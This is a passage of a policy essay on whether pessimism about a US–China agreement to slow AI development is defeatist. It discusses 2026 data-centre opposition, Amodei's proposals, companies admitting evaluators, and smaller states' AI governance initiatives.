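American voters may have pushed in the same direction. The exit poll for the midterm elections on 3 November showed that AI and data centres mattered to many voters. The result came too late to cause the September essay or the accord, though politicians and executives could read opinion polls before then. The election might have had more influence on Amodei's proposal for legislation at the end of November, when a new Congress was about to take office.

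By then, local campaigns had achieved more than any industry statement. According to The Brussels Times, opposition blocked or delayed about 75 data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, while Amodei was still calling a slowdown untenable. Together, the campaigns may have slowed the supply of computing power, whether or not the residents thought anyone could stop AI.

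### Fear of China

Fear of a rival best explains why the two governments held back, and it is also the main reason people in both countries believe restraint is futile.

The events of 2026 are a weak test of whether pessimism about cooperation was the obstacle. Amodei withdrew his claim that slowing AI was untenable, but continued to say that stopping was infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A government worried about China heard little that should have made it more confident of Chinese restraint. The best test would have been for American and Chinese leaders both to tell their publics that the other side would keep an agreement, but this didn't happen.

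The companies' behavior is slightly better evidence that expectations matter. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators soon after Anthropic made it, which is what the threshold model predicts when one participant's move meets another's condition for joining. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller concession than stopping a training run, and OpenAI might have made the same promise anyway after the Hugging Face attack.

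Three months is also a short time to judge the effect on governments. More than three years passed between the Gilpatric committee's report and the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. What happened in the autumn of 2026 is not enough evidence to conclude that Washington and Beijing will never agree to a limit.

### Is pessimism about a treaty defeatist?

Some commentators concluded within weeks that a slowdown would not happen. After Trump and the Chinese government rejected Amodei's proposal, Alberto wrote, "So I guess it ain't happening." He was right that neither leader wanted a slowdown. But a first refusal is weak evidence of how a negotiation will end, and the two governments agreed to a narrower dialogue later that month.

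Critics like thezvi think that AI executives give up on an agreement too easily. He thinks the danger from China would be manageable if the United States slowed down, because the United States has a large lead and other ways to restrain China. He also points out that "infeasible and undesirable" combines two objections, and he wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country took part. If Amodei said yes, his remaining objection would be about enforcement and trust, which engineers and diplomats could work on. If he said no, more optimism about China wouldn't change his position.

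Not everyone who is pessimistic about a treaty is a defeatist. Someone can want an agreement, look carefully at Chinese and American interests and still judge it unlikely. "Defeatist" better describes a person who could help bring about an agreement but predicts failure and stops trying. Amodei's January essay came close to this. By September he was proposing negotiations that he thought would barely be possible, which is reasonable for a pessimist.

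### Smaller states and the choice of a bloc

Most governments can't build frontier AI, but they can join a coalition. Schoemaker worries that forecasts of unstoppable superintelligence make these governments think only about which power to follow. Some events of 2026 fit his account. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, on 29 July. The Brussels Times describes the September summit as a conversation that excluded the rest of the world, including Europe.

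But smaller states also made their own proposals that autumn, such as Singapore's UN convention and the 21-country call for mandatory testing. These governments evidently thought they could do more than choose a bloc. Their proposals are not binding so far, and most concern testing, incident reports or access rather than the speed of development.

Schoemaker's worry applies best to what the proposals leave out. Singapore's foreign minister, for example, had already given up on asking for a pause. He may have been right that the United States and China would refuse, but countries with no frontier companies have the least to lose from asking. If they don't ask, the two governments can keep refusing without having to explain why.
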